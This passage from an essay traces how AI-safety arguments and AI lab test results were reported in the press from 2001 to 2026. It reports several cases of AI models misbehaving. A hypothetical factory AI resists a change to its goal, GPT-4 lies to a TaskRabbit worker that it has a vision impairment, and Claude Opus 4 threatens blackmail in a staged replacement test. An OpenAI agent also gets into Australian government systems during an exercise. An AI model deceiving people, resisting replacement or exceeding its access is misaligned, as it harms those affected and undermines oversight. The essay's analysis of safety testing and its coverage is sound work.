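Yudkowsky emailed McCullagh that afternoon. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) praised the article's title and summary but thought it said too much about him and nothing about Friendly AI's specific proposals. He wrote that one sentence would have been enough to intrigue people, and suggested "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do". He didn't mind the hostile quotation, and he blamed part of the problem on his own inexperience. Criticism of the institute for having no code bothered him more. The institute told everyone that it had none and begged for money to write some, he said, yet people "actually get all *angry* at us for not having code".

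He would have had a stronger case if he hadn't told McCullagh that the institute had something "pretty near the code level", which any fairly advanced AI project could readily implement, because anyone who hears that will ask to see it. The attention to his life story was also predictable. A reporter can check someone's age and schooling in an afternoon, but not a theory of machine motivation, and there was no program to try.

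Friends asked for code as well. On the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, Eugen Leitl sided with the anonymous researcher and wrote, "Nothing convinces better than a killer demo." Tymes (2001) agreed in the same thread. Months earlier, he had offered to program part of the design, and Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for notes that still hadn't appeared. Tymes said the article might attract people who could build the system, and warned that there might not be another chance for years.

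Yudkowsky (2001) answered that the institute had one full-time employee, who was busy. He had also nearly had a demonstration. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had asked him how to make Webmind, Goertzel's commercial system, friendly. Yudkowsky wrote a paper with diagrams in about a week, but then Webmind collapsed, which left him without a test case. Gingell (2001), a programmer who wanted to hear about the new language instead, compared work on friendliness to choosing an airbag for "an imaginary hydrogen bomb".

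That same week, Arctic Fox (2001) mentioned on the Extropians' list that subscribers to SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, were discussing how the institute should handle the media. By June at least one Extropian considered the media "almost pure evil". Goertzel (2001) was calmer, writing that reporters had twisted his interviews many times, sometimes to his advantage. He suggested that the group start its own magazine.

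### A short explainer and a film

*What is Friendly AI?* (2001) appeared on KurzweilAI.net, the website of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, two weeks after the Wired article. The institute may already have been working on it, so it isn't necessarily a response, but it supplies what Yudkowsky had found missing from McCullagh's article. It explains that a machine has no hostile nature unless somebody builds one in, so friendliness isn't a set of restraints on that nature. It adds that by the time an AI stops wanting to be friendly, "you've already lost".

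The best passage describes a hypothetical factory AI that has one absolute goal, to paint cars green, and can change its own programming. The factory then decides that it wants red cars. The AI predicts that if the programmers change its goal, it will paint cars red from then on. It judges that outcome by its current goal, under which red cars are a failure, so it resists the change, without malice or any wish to survive for its own sake.

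The proposed solution is for the AI to treat its goal as a guess about what the programmers meant. The explainer compares this to learning a fact from a programmer. If a programmer types that the sky is blue, a sensible AI concludes that it probably is, because the programmer probably knows. If the programmer adds the next day that the sky is purple at night, the AI updates its belief, since the programmer was its only reason for believing the first version. Goals can work the same way, but only if someone designs the AI like that from the start. An AI that treats its goal as correct by definition has no reason to let anyone redesign it.

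This is a good explanation that someone with no technical training can follow. But it is surrounded by phrases such as "volition-based Friendliness" and "causal validity semantics", and its first few paragraphs are about what Hollywood gets wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether people understood it. Still, the missing code wasn't what stopped the institute from explaining its main idea, because the car example needs no code. McCullagh could have used the example if he had been given it in time.

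In 2004 the institute tried to reach the audience of *I, Robot*, a film that Twentieth Century Fox was about to release. It was based on Asimov's stories, in which three laws oblige robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, called for volunteers to build a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" before the film opened on 16 July. He wanted writers, designers, and promoters who could get the site high in search results for phrases related to the film. The institute had very little money. For March and April, the bulletin lists $8,600 in one-off gifts and five regular donors who together gave $280 a month.

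Using the film *I, Robot* for publicity was sensible, because millions of people were about to spend two hours thinking about whether rules can keep robots safe. The film even has a central computer that decides it must take control of people in order to protect them. The Singularity Institute's press release, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), doesn't use this. It calls the film's constraints "extremely dangerous" without naming any way they could go wrong, and contrasts them with the institute's own "advanced technical research for creating a mind that is humane in nature", which it doesn't describe either. Reporters would have had to visit the website to find the argument. At least one blogger pasted in the whole release the day after the film opened.

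By then the institute also had a principled reason for having no working system to show. Emerson reports that it planned to build the world's first AGI but would not start until it had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity. This is a reasonable rule for a group that believes its product could end the world. The institute's successor, MIRI, still declines to build demonstrations, though for other reasons.

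### Whether strange claims hurt the cause, 2010

In 2010 a graduate student in mathematics published a complaint on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* argues that people judge a cause by whoever they first hear about it from. If a speaker makes a claim that the audience can't believe, they think less of the speaker and then of everything the speaker supports. Other people keep away from those causes to avoid being associated with them. So an unbelievable claim, even a true one, can make people less willing to think about existential risk than if they had never heard it.

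The student's main example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, one colleague would take responsibility for the planet's safety and another would have to recognise "another Eliezer Yudkowsky" if one turned up. Most of the clever people the student knew who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't find him credible. The post recommends that donors withhold their money until the institute makes its staff more careful.

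Some readers thought this was too mild. One, who had been persuaded on the site that technological risks deserve more attention, still saw things there that looked like "crackpottery". Another said the problem went beyond presentation. People who study epidemics have to get their work past reviewers and funders, which gives outsiders a reason to believe them, but the institute had little contact with the computer science departments whose future work it worried about.

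Other readers defended bluntness, arguing that audiences notice when someone waters down a view and that Yudkowsky sounded most reasonable when he answered awkward questions directly. One had become interested in the subject only because Yudkowsky's other writing was so clear. Another asked why ordinary people's opinions mattered if a small group of specialists would have to solve the problem. On that view, someone who thinks the institute is mad does it no more harm than someone who has never heard of it. According to the post, the institute's president, Michael Vassar, thought that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be much help, though the student acknowledged that this might be a misunderstanding.

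Both sides relied on personal acquaintances, and both could be right about them, since strange claims could repel most people and still attract a few who turn out to be very useful. Whether that is acceptable depends on whom the organisation needs. It can put off thousands of people and still succeed if it needs twenty brilliant researchers, but not if it needs voters or the goodwill of the computer scientists who review papers and hand out grants. The institute had never quite decided which of these groups it needed. In 2014 the student added a note saying that the post had rested on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute and no longer applied to it. In the note, the student kept the general worry but gave it less weight.

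The question came up again within months, when arundelo (2011) shared a segment from American public radio in *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*. The segment's one quotation from Yudkowsky included the phrase "intergalactic civilization". One reader cringed because the phrase sounded like science fiction even to a bright and sympathetic listener. Another replied that hardly anyone would care about an academic treatment of the subject, while plenty of people would read on about an intergalactic civilisation that an AI might destroy. A third would have started with mass unemployment. Nobody in the thread had evidence about which of these reactions was typical of listeners.

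### Two pages for journalists

Around 2014, after MIRI published a 50-page booklet called *Smarter than Us*, people asked for something shorter to hand to reporters. *AI risk, executive summary* was a draft of that shorter document, posted on LessWrong for criticism. It had seven bullet points followed by about two pages of text. The text begins by saying that the risk doesn't resemble the Terminator, because extreme intelligence isn't one of that robot's distinguishing features. It compares people with chimpanzees, whose brains are not much smaller than ours and whose survival now depends on us. Then it describes a spam filter that becomes very powerful and finds that killing everyone would be an effective way to stop spam.

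The critics found real problems. One said that two pages was "1.75 pages too long", since reporters would take their impression from the bullet points and ignore the rest. The summary was already far shorter than the 740 kilobytes the institute had offered reporters thirteen years earlier. Another critic noticed that readers are first asked to imagine the AI as a committee of Edison, Plato, Oprah and others, and then told not to think of it as human. The same critic kept picturing familiar people, such as a Wall Street banker, in the summary's scenarios of AI power, and so didn't feel that the danger was new. Someone else pointed out that Skynet, the computer behind the Terminator, is a superintelligence that turns on humanity, which is roughly the risk the summary describes.

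The hardest problem was how certain to sound. Reporters wouldn't believe a summary saying that AI will surpass people, and they wouldn't care about one saying only that it could some day. One reader recommended changing "the AI would" to "the AI might" throughout, which was more accurate and strong enough for the argument. Another wanted stronger wording, because phrases like "reasons to suspect" don't make anybody act. The author had deliberately made the text rather dull, because the subject already seemed "far out".

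A commenter suggested trying the draft on a sympathetic but critical outsider. The writer asked whether the commenter knew one, because "We seem to have browbeaten most of the locals to our point of view". The commenter didn't, and proposed emailing a technology reporter. That would have been more useful than the rest of the thread, in which people who had argued about AI for years guessed how a reporter on deadline would read two pages.

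### The open letter of 2015

The Future of Life Institute, then a new organisation, had far better connections. On 2 January 2015 it gathered about 70 researchers at a hotel in Puerto Rico for three days. It invited no reporters and didn't announce the meeting, so that people could speak freely. Afterwards it published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which called for research on "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" while avoiding pitfalls. A longer companion document described possible research and included a section on superintelligence.

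Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) angrily criticizes how CNET and the BBC covered another open letter about AI. It concludes that many journalists aren't just missing the point: "They are lying to you." CNET's headline was about protecting mankind from machines, and the BBC's was about experts reining in AI research. Neither story quoted anyone who had helped to write the letter. Both relied on Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had warned about AI but didn't work in the field.

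Its writer, unlike the others, had interviewed people by phone. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell who contributed to the letter, said it was meant partly to calm the press. Superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us", he said, and a few people could study it. He worried more about systems that pursue a goal in ways nobody anticipated, such as a mortgage program that breaks privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. He also doubted whether computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, but AI systems have since done so. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that coverage had focused almost entirely on superintelligence.

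Then Musk announced that he was giving $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial, which the Future of Life Institute would administer as grants, and talked about scenarios in which civilisation doesn't recover. Popular Science added an update admitting that its article had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. It had described the letter correctly but drawn too reassuring a conclusion from it. CNET and the BBC had misdescribed the letter, but they weren't entirely wrong about the people behind it.

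The letter made this confusion easy because, like the one-sentence statement of 2023, it had to suit people who disagreed. Selman could sign it because it was mostly about ordinary reliability, and others could sign it because the companion document took superintelligence seriously. Reporters had to decide which of these was the real story. Nobody had offered them a briefing or a spokesperson in advance, so the easiest way was to look up what the most famous people had said about AI. In this case the researchers' silence left the story to celebrities rather than to companies. A briefing might have prevented the worst headlines, but one case can't establish that, and few editors would have chosen a story about a mortgage program over one about Hawking.

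### Goertzel's Sputnik moment

Goertzel, who had lost Webmind in 2001, thought that these explanations mattered little. In 2011 he argued that AGI needed a "Sputnik moment", a demonstration so impressive that people outside the field could no longer dismiss AGI. The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in October 1957, and within a year the United States had founded NASA and was spending heavily on science education. Engineers had known for years that a satellite was possible, but politicians and the public needed to see one in orbit. Goertzel likewise expected non-specialists to give AGI attention and money only after a machine had impressed them.

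The events of 2001 fit half of this. The institute had no machine, and people refused to take it seriously for that reason. But the people who asked for running code were a prominent researcher and programmers on a mailing list. McCullagh, who was not a specialist, wrote his article even though there was none. Specialists know that promising theories of AI often fail when someone tries to program them, so they have more reason than a reporter to wait for the program.

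The 2015 letter is a clearer counterexample, at least to the word "only". It made headlines around the world, and a $10 million donation from Musk followed, without any demonstration of AGI. Musk had publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, a book of arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the previous summer. But he had also invested in DeepMind, the London AI company, and knew about its progress from the inside, so even in his case it is hard to separate the influence of the arguments from that of working systems. His donation also does not prove that the wider public had changed its mind or understood what the letter was about.

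The perceptron raises a different difficulty, because an audience can't easily see how far a simple program is from a mind. The Navy's event, staged nine months after Sputnik, impressed non-specialists with a program that could barely sort cards. Sputnik's orbit proved that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite, but a program that learns left from right or holds a short conversation doesn't prove that its designer can build a mind.

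Goertzel later tried to create the moment himself as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, a company known for robots with lifelike faces. He planned to run the robots on OpenCog, his open-source AI software, so that people could meet an advanced AI face to face. The best-known of these robots, Sophia, appeared on talk shows and at conferences, and Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship in October 2017. Much of its conversation was scripted. Goertzel told James Vincent of The Verge that year that people had no idea what he meant when he described his work on logical inference, but "a beautiful smiling robot face" made them feel that AGI might be near. He admitted that some of them overestimated the robot, but thought this was better than believing AGI was impossible. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared Sophia to a conjuring trick.

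Goertzel was right that a face persuades people faster than an explanation does. But people came away with a false belief about Sophia, and the robot would have been just as persuasive if AGI had been a century away. Hanson Robotics chose what Sophia did in public, just as Rosenblatt had chosen the cards for his demonstration. ChatGPT, by contrast, let people ask their own questions, including ones it got wrong.

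## Recent cases: how laboratory announcements and test results became news

By 2019 AI laboratories had systems that did surprising things, so critics could no longer dismiss the laboratories for having no running code. But each laboratory still decided who could use its system, which results to publish, and when. The cases below are well known largely because something went wrong in how they were described, so they probably aren't typical.

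### GPT-2, February 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced GPT-2, a program that predicts the next word of a text and can therefore write whole paragraphs. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), came with a technical paper and a version of GPT-2 about 8% of the full size. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the data because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as misleading news and automated spam.

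OpenAI's staff called the decision an experiment and wrote that they weren't sure it was right. They admitted that they had chosen the samples by hand, that a good one took a few tries, and that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. They didn't call GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and they expected that other researchers could reproduce it and hoped only to gain some time for discussion.

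The next day, the Independent published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), which attributed that judgment to OpenAI. Further down, Cockburn mentioned that the best-known sample, about unicorns that speak English, had reportedly taken ten attempts. He also quoted OpenAI's estimate that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects. TechRadar's headline, *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*, doesn't identify who made the judgment.

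OpenAI had contributed to the impression that GPT-2 was dangerous. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, it emailed selected journalists under embargo, and about half of the email was about GPT-2 and the rest about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they worried mostly about text generators as a class, and simply hadn't been certain that GPT-2 was harmless. A journalist who read about both in one email could easily conclude that the worry was about GPT-2 in particular.

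The Next Web suggested a duller headline, "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator". That would have been accurate, but it would have misled people too, by making the work seem less important than it was. OpenAI had written that it expected more computing power and data to improve such models further, and that approach led to ChatGPT less than four years later.

Journalists had more access to GPT-2 than scientists did. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) confirms that OpenAI let reporters try it, while Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that he knew of no researcher who had seen the large model. The digital-rights group EFF objected that outsiders therefore couldn't judge how advanced or frightening GPT-2 was, and that OpenAI had published a list of general risks but no rigorous assessment. Letting reporters try the system did not prevent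 "too dangerous" headlines. They could see that GPT-2 wrote well, but they couldn't test OpenAI's worry, which was about what other people would do with it.

François Chollet, creator of the software library Keras, called the affair a publicity stunt, VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, replied to critics that the designers of Twitter and Facebook hadn't considered what their products might do to democracy. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that people who build AGI will need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody has to create them. Both are reasons for holding back a model, but neither is a reason to let reporters use it before researchers. Jeremy Howard, a founder of Fast.ai, told Axios that OpenAI had done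 the right thing but communicated it "sub-optimally".

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was courting attention, while people who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased, according to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half the size, so doubling the size added little credibility. Researchers who study extremism adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda, which supports OpenAI's original concern.

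The lack of known misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the risk was small to begin with. By August several people had reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part, including Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who made an open version. That makes it more likely that the risk was small. OpenAI conceded that it couldn't know about every threat.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker, March 2023

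When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card that described a test by a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center. The center, whose testing team later became METR, is unrelated to ARC Prize. It tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and concluded that they could not.

Most people who heard about the test heard only one anecdote from it. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out robots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution.

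Vice's *GPT-4 hired unwitting TaskRabbit worker* quoted OpenAI's description at length and named the testers. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Impersonated a Blind Person to Fool a Taskrabbit* attributed the behavior to ChatGPT, which millions of people were using, instead of GPT-4, the model tested. It also described the test as OpenAI's own. Someone who read only the Gizmodo headline might have wondered whether the chatbot they used was hiring people.

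Futurism made the opposite mistake. OpenAI had written that when the testers asked GPT-4 to reason out loud, it reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot. Futurism reported that the model "was prompted" with this reasoning, so its readers would have thought the testers had told the model to lie. Business Insider kept OpenAI's wording, which made it clear that the excuse came from the model.

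The testers' help was harder for reporters to get right, because OpenAI's anecdote didn't mention it. The Alignment Research Center later wrote that the story had attracted more attention than it expected. It explained that its staff had let humans help the model when it got stuck for seemingly trivial reasons, because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond those of current models. This is a sensible way to look for early signs of danger, but it means the anecdote didn't show what GPT-4 could do alone.

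The blogger thinkingaides read the group's six-page account of the episode and reports in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* that the testers gave GPT-4 the details of a debit card with $250 on it. The only task they initially set was to get a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service and send back the login. So GPT-4 didn't come up with the plan to recruit a person, though most retellings imply that it did. It does seem to have come up with the lie.

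Outsiders could use GPT-4 in March 2023, but they couldn't repeat this test because they didn't have the early version or the testers' instructions. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of things that went wrong with AI, lists the story as *Incident 498*. The entry attributes the story to researchers, but readers can't tell from its title that the incident was a test.

### The blackmail test, May and June 2025

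Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The company's 120-page report on the model, *System Card* (2025), included for the first time a detailed assessment of whether the model might act against its developers' intentions.

In one scenario, the testers asked Claude to act as an assistant at an invented company. They gave it emails implying that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario to leave Claude only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. It said that when Claude had more options, it strongly preferred honest ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

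Most headlines didn't mention that the company in the test was invented. Fortune's headline was *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025), although a summary just below it called the test fictional. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* sounds like a real event in a workplace. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* replaces the fictional engineer with Anthropic's own staff, though the article describes the invented company.

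Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) has a better headline, because this kind of test can reveal an ability. But the article also describes the emails as being about Claude's "creators".

Notebookcheck's *Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* reports in its headline that the model did this in 84% of "self-preservation tests". Anthropic reported that figure for one version of one scenario, in which the emails described Claude's replacement as more capable and sharing Claude's values. Anthropic had built the scenario to make blackmail tempting, so the figure doesn't indicate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

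Claude really wrote the threats, and the testers hadn't told it to, so the fictional company isn't a reason to dismiss the result either. The testers invented the engineer so that they could test for dangerous behavior without putting a real person at risk. A good one-sentence account would include the threat, the invented setting and Claude's lack of other options. None of the headlines above includes more than one of these.

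The document's length may have been part of the problem. The developer Simon Willison noticed that it was nearly three times as long as the previous model's, and in Willison, *System Card*, he recommended it to fans of "enjoyable hard science fiction". A reporter with 120 pages to read on launch day will probably choose the most vivid passage. Axios put blackmail in the headline, though it also explained that Anthropic had put Opus 4 in a higher risk category largely because it might help people make nuclear or biological weapons, which is arguably the bigger news.

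Anthropic had also supplied the vivid word "blackmail". Belshaw's blog post, *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, took its title from the system card. Anthropic could hardly have avoided the word, because it plainly describes what Claude did.

Outsiders could check this claim more easily than the GPT-4 anecdote, because Anthropic released Opus 4 the day it published the card and anyone could try a similar scenario. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* reported that Anthropic researcher Aengus Lynch also warned on X that day that "It's not just Claude". In June Anthropic supported his warning with a study of 16 models from several companies, in which many of the models also resorted to blackmail. It released the code for its experiments and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The study made the result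 much more credible, but it came out a month after most people had read about Claude and the engineer.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Amodei and Clark both signed the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic faced a similar choice with a far more capable model. The company believed Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the model "could reshape cybersecurity". On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced that it would share the model through a programme called Project Glasswing with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The partners would use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a tool as good.

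Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was also a partner and offered the model to customers on an approved list. Its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), which is also a sales page, calls this a "deliberately cautious approach" that gives priority to companies and volunteers whose software hundreds of millions of people rely on.

Reporters handled this announcement more carefully than the one in 2019. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes the claim of extraordinary risk to Anthropic in its first sentence. AInauten's *Anthropic just made AI scarier* (2026) has a cruder headline, but its text explains that Anthropic was restricting access "at least for now".

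Within hours of the announcement, surprisetalk (2026) shared Slate's seven-year-old story about GPT-2 on a forum for programmers, without comment, under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. One person replied that AI companies had overhyped their models for years and asked for a compilation of such moments. People evidently remembered GPT-2 as a false alarm, as one would expect if more of them had seen the headline than OpenAI's hedges.

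But the two announcements differ in what outsiders could find out:

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory feared | People would flood the internet with convincing fake text | People would find and exploit flaws in software |
| Who could use the full model at first | A few reporters | Eleven partners and other approved organisations |
| What the public could try | A much smaller version | Nothing |
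| How someone could test the fear | Wait and see what people do | Ask the software's owners whether the flaws are real |
| When the public got the model | After nine months, complete | After two months, with limits on risky uses |

The public had less information in 2026, but the claim was easier to test. A program's maintainers can usually tell whether a reported flaw exists, whereas nobody could tell by inspecting GPT-2 how many fake articles people would write with it. Google and Microsoft build rival models, so they had little reason to flatter Anthropic, but they weren't neutral, since they had joined the programme and appeared in its announcement.

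Anthropic and the US government both continued to treat the danger as real. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations. The unofficial site mythos.one reports that by 9 June anyone could use a public version called Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but passes risky cybersecurity requests to an older model. The public could therefore test the new model's writing and reasoning, but not the cybersecurity ability that had caused the alarm. According to the news items on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 temporarily, and it restored the model for some American organisations once the government approved. No government restricted GPT-2. The official controls are evidence against the idea that Anthropic was only seeking publicity, though they do not measure what the model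 can do.

### OpenAI's agents and the Australian government, 2026

A laboratory can also mislead people by disclosing an incident late. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests. In mid-August it found that one of its agents had also got into Australian government systems on 18 June. The agent had been researching public spending on medicines during an internal exercise, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026).

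OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which compiles other outlets' reports, notes that the email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Someone read it on 11 September. The agency told Australia's cyber-intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The public found out a day or so later.

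Reporters described the delay differently in their headlines. In Fortune, Forlini (2026), *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, called the hack the latest incident that the company "didn't know about for months". TechSpot wrote that OpenAI took three months to disclose it. Kobie (2026) quoted Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

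These headlines are all fair, but they suggest different failings, some of monitoring and some of candour. OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done for about two months, then knew for nearly four weeks without telling the people affected. A reader who learns only that disclosure took three months will probably assume that OpenAI hid the incident the whole time. The headlines also leave out the twelve days Services Australia took to ask OpenAI for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

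The phrase "hacked Medicare" may also make people think of their medical records. But OpenAI named a page of Medicare statistics and a report file in its email, and Kobie's article is about access to health statistics.

OpenAI has explained that it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, and has accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner. Waiting until the facts are complete is good practice for a press release but not for a warning. In 2019 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling the owner of a faulty system first and the public after a repair. EFF objected that the term made no sense for GPT-2, because fake news has no owner to repair it. In the Australian case there was an owner, so responsible disclosure would have meant telling Services Australia in August.

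By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, most of them from May or June. The company was very open about its own failures, but outsiders knew about most of these cases only because OpenAI chose to look for them and write them up. In the Medicare case, Australian ministers released the email, so reporters could compare what OpenAI had told the government with what it told the public. Services Australia could examine its own systems, but only OpenAI had a full record of what its agent had done.

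### Axios and Amodei, November 2026

The last dispute began with a news story rather than a laboratory document. On 25 November 2026 Axios published Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. It reported that some people inside Anthropic think sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from humans, and it cited earlier remarks by Amodei. The story carried a second headline, "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will".

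Letting an AI make certain decisions, giving up human agency, and surrendering free will are three different things. A passenger on a plane lets the autopilot make decisions and still has free will. The first headline also presents the views of some employees as the whole company's vision.

Amodei replied on X the same day. Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender free will "absurd" and wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern people, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of Axios's follow-up, gives his examples of such tasks: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from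 start to finish. He thinks more independence for AI is clearly desirable in many such cases and will save lives.

He also argued that nobody who had carefully read his writing or interviews could reasonably reach the conclusion he was denying. His essays and interviews are public, so anyone can check this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out, however, that he didn't address the earlier remarks. He rebutted the headline convincingly but left open whether Mills had represented those remarks fairly. Axios stood by its report. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic's employees believe, so whether they accept that part of the story depends on how far they trust Axios.

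The people quoted had business reasons to take part. Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had both spoken up for human control, work for Anthropic's competitors. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that one of his rivals, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, agreed with him.

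Within a day, headlines had presented Amodei in three different roles. Axios's first story presented his company as wanting to give up human agency, most of the follow-ups reported his denial, and Newsweek's headline had him warning everybody else. None of these headlines conveys his distinction between governing and completing a task. The difficult questions are about that distinction, because an AI that decides which patients get a scarce treatment is completing a task and, in a sense, governing people.

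### Where the errors began

| Case | What went wrong at the source | What went wrong in the newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI's email mixed one model with a general worry | Headlines had its creators calling it "too dangerous" |
| GPT-4 | The anecdote left out the testers' help and the task they had set | Gizmodo blamed ChatGPT; Futurism mistook the model's reasoning for an instruction |
| Blackmail test | Little, though the caveats were inside a 120-page document | A fictional engineer became a real one, or became Claude's creators |
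| Mythos Preview | Anthropic made a claim that the public couldn't test | Little, apart from one crude headline |
| Medicare breach | OpenAI took nearly four weeks to tell the people affected | Headlines blurred the time OpenAI didn't know with the time it didn't tell |
| Axios dispute | Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks | "Free will" replaced decision-making; some employees' views became a company's vision |

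Most of the newsroom errors were in headlines, and in several cases the same article contained the correction. Cockburn quoted OpenAI's estimate of how often GPT-2 failed, and Fortune described the blackmail test as fictional directly below a headline that left this out. Editors could have fixed most of these headlines by adding a few words, such as "in a staged test". Laboratories can help by writing a short summary that puts the test conditions and the result in the same sentence, so that reporters are more likely to copy both.

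Readers and reporters couldn't correct errors that began at the source. Even a careful reader of OpenAI's March 2023 anecdote about the CAPTCHA couldn't have learned from it that the testers had told GPT-4 to recruit a person. Australian reporters couldn't have written about the breach in July, when OpenAI itself didn't know about it.

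## What analyses of press releases and news coverage show

The cases in the last section were chosen because they contain errors, so they can't show how often reporters drop caveats or how often an error was already in the material they received. To measure this, researchers have to count errors in texts selected without regard to whether they contain any.

### How content analysis works

The headlines about Claude Opus 4 and blackmail can serve as a small example of content analysis. Such an analysis starts with a *sample frame*, a rule for which texts to include, set before anyone reads them. The rule might be to include every English-language news story about Opus 4 from its first week. The headlines quoted earlier weren't chosen by such a rule, but the six from Fortune, The Decoder, Ynetnews, Axios, Notebookcheck and IBTimes UK are enough to show the arithmetic.

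Next, coders need a rule. They could mark a headline "yes" if it tells readers that the blackmail happened in a test, and "no" otherwise. Notebookcheck and IBTimes UK both mentioned a test, so they get a "yes", while Fortune, The Decoder and Ynetnews get a "no". Axios wrote that the model "shows ability" to blackmail, and coders might disagree on whether that hints at a test.

If two coders disagree only about the Axios headline, they agree on five headlines out of six, or 83%. But one said yes three times and the other twice, and two people answering at random in those proportions would agree half the time. A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance (83% minus 50%) by the most possible (100% minus 50%), which gives 0.67. Researchers usually hope for about 0.8, so these coders should probably tighten the rule to require the word "test" or "fictional"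 and start again. Two of the six headlines pass under the tighter rule.

That count doesn't show what readers believed. Some read past the headline, and most people never saw any of the six. Even wording that critics consider misleading may have little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, an experiment on Americans, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that describing AI in human terms made little immediate difference to readers' views.

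### Where exaggeration in health news comes from

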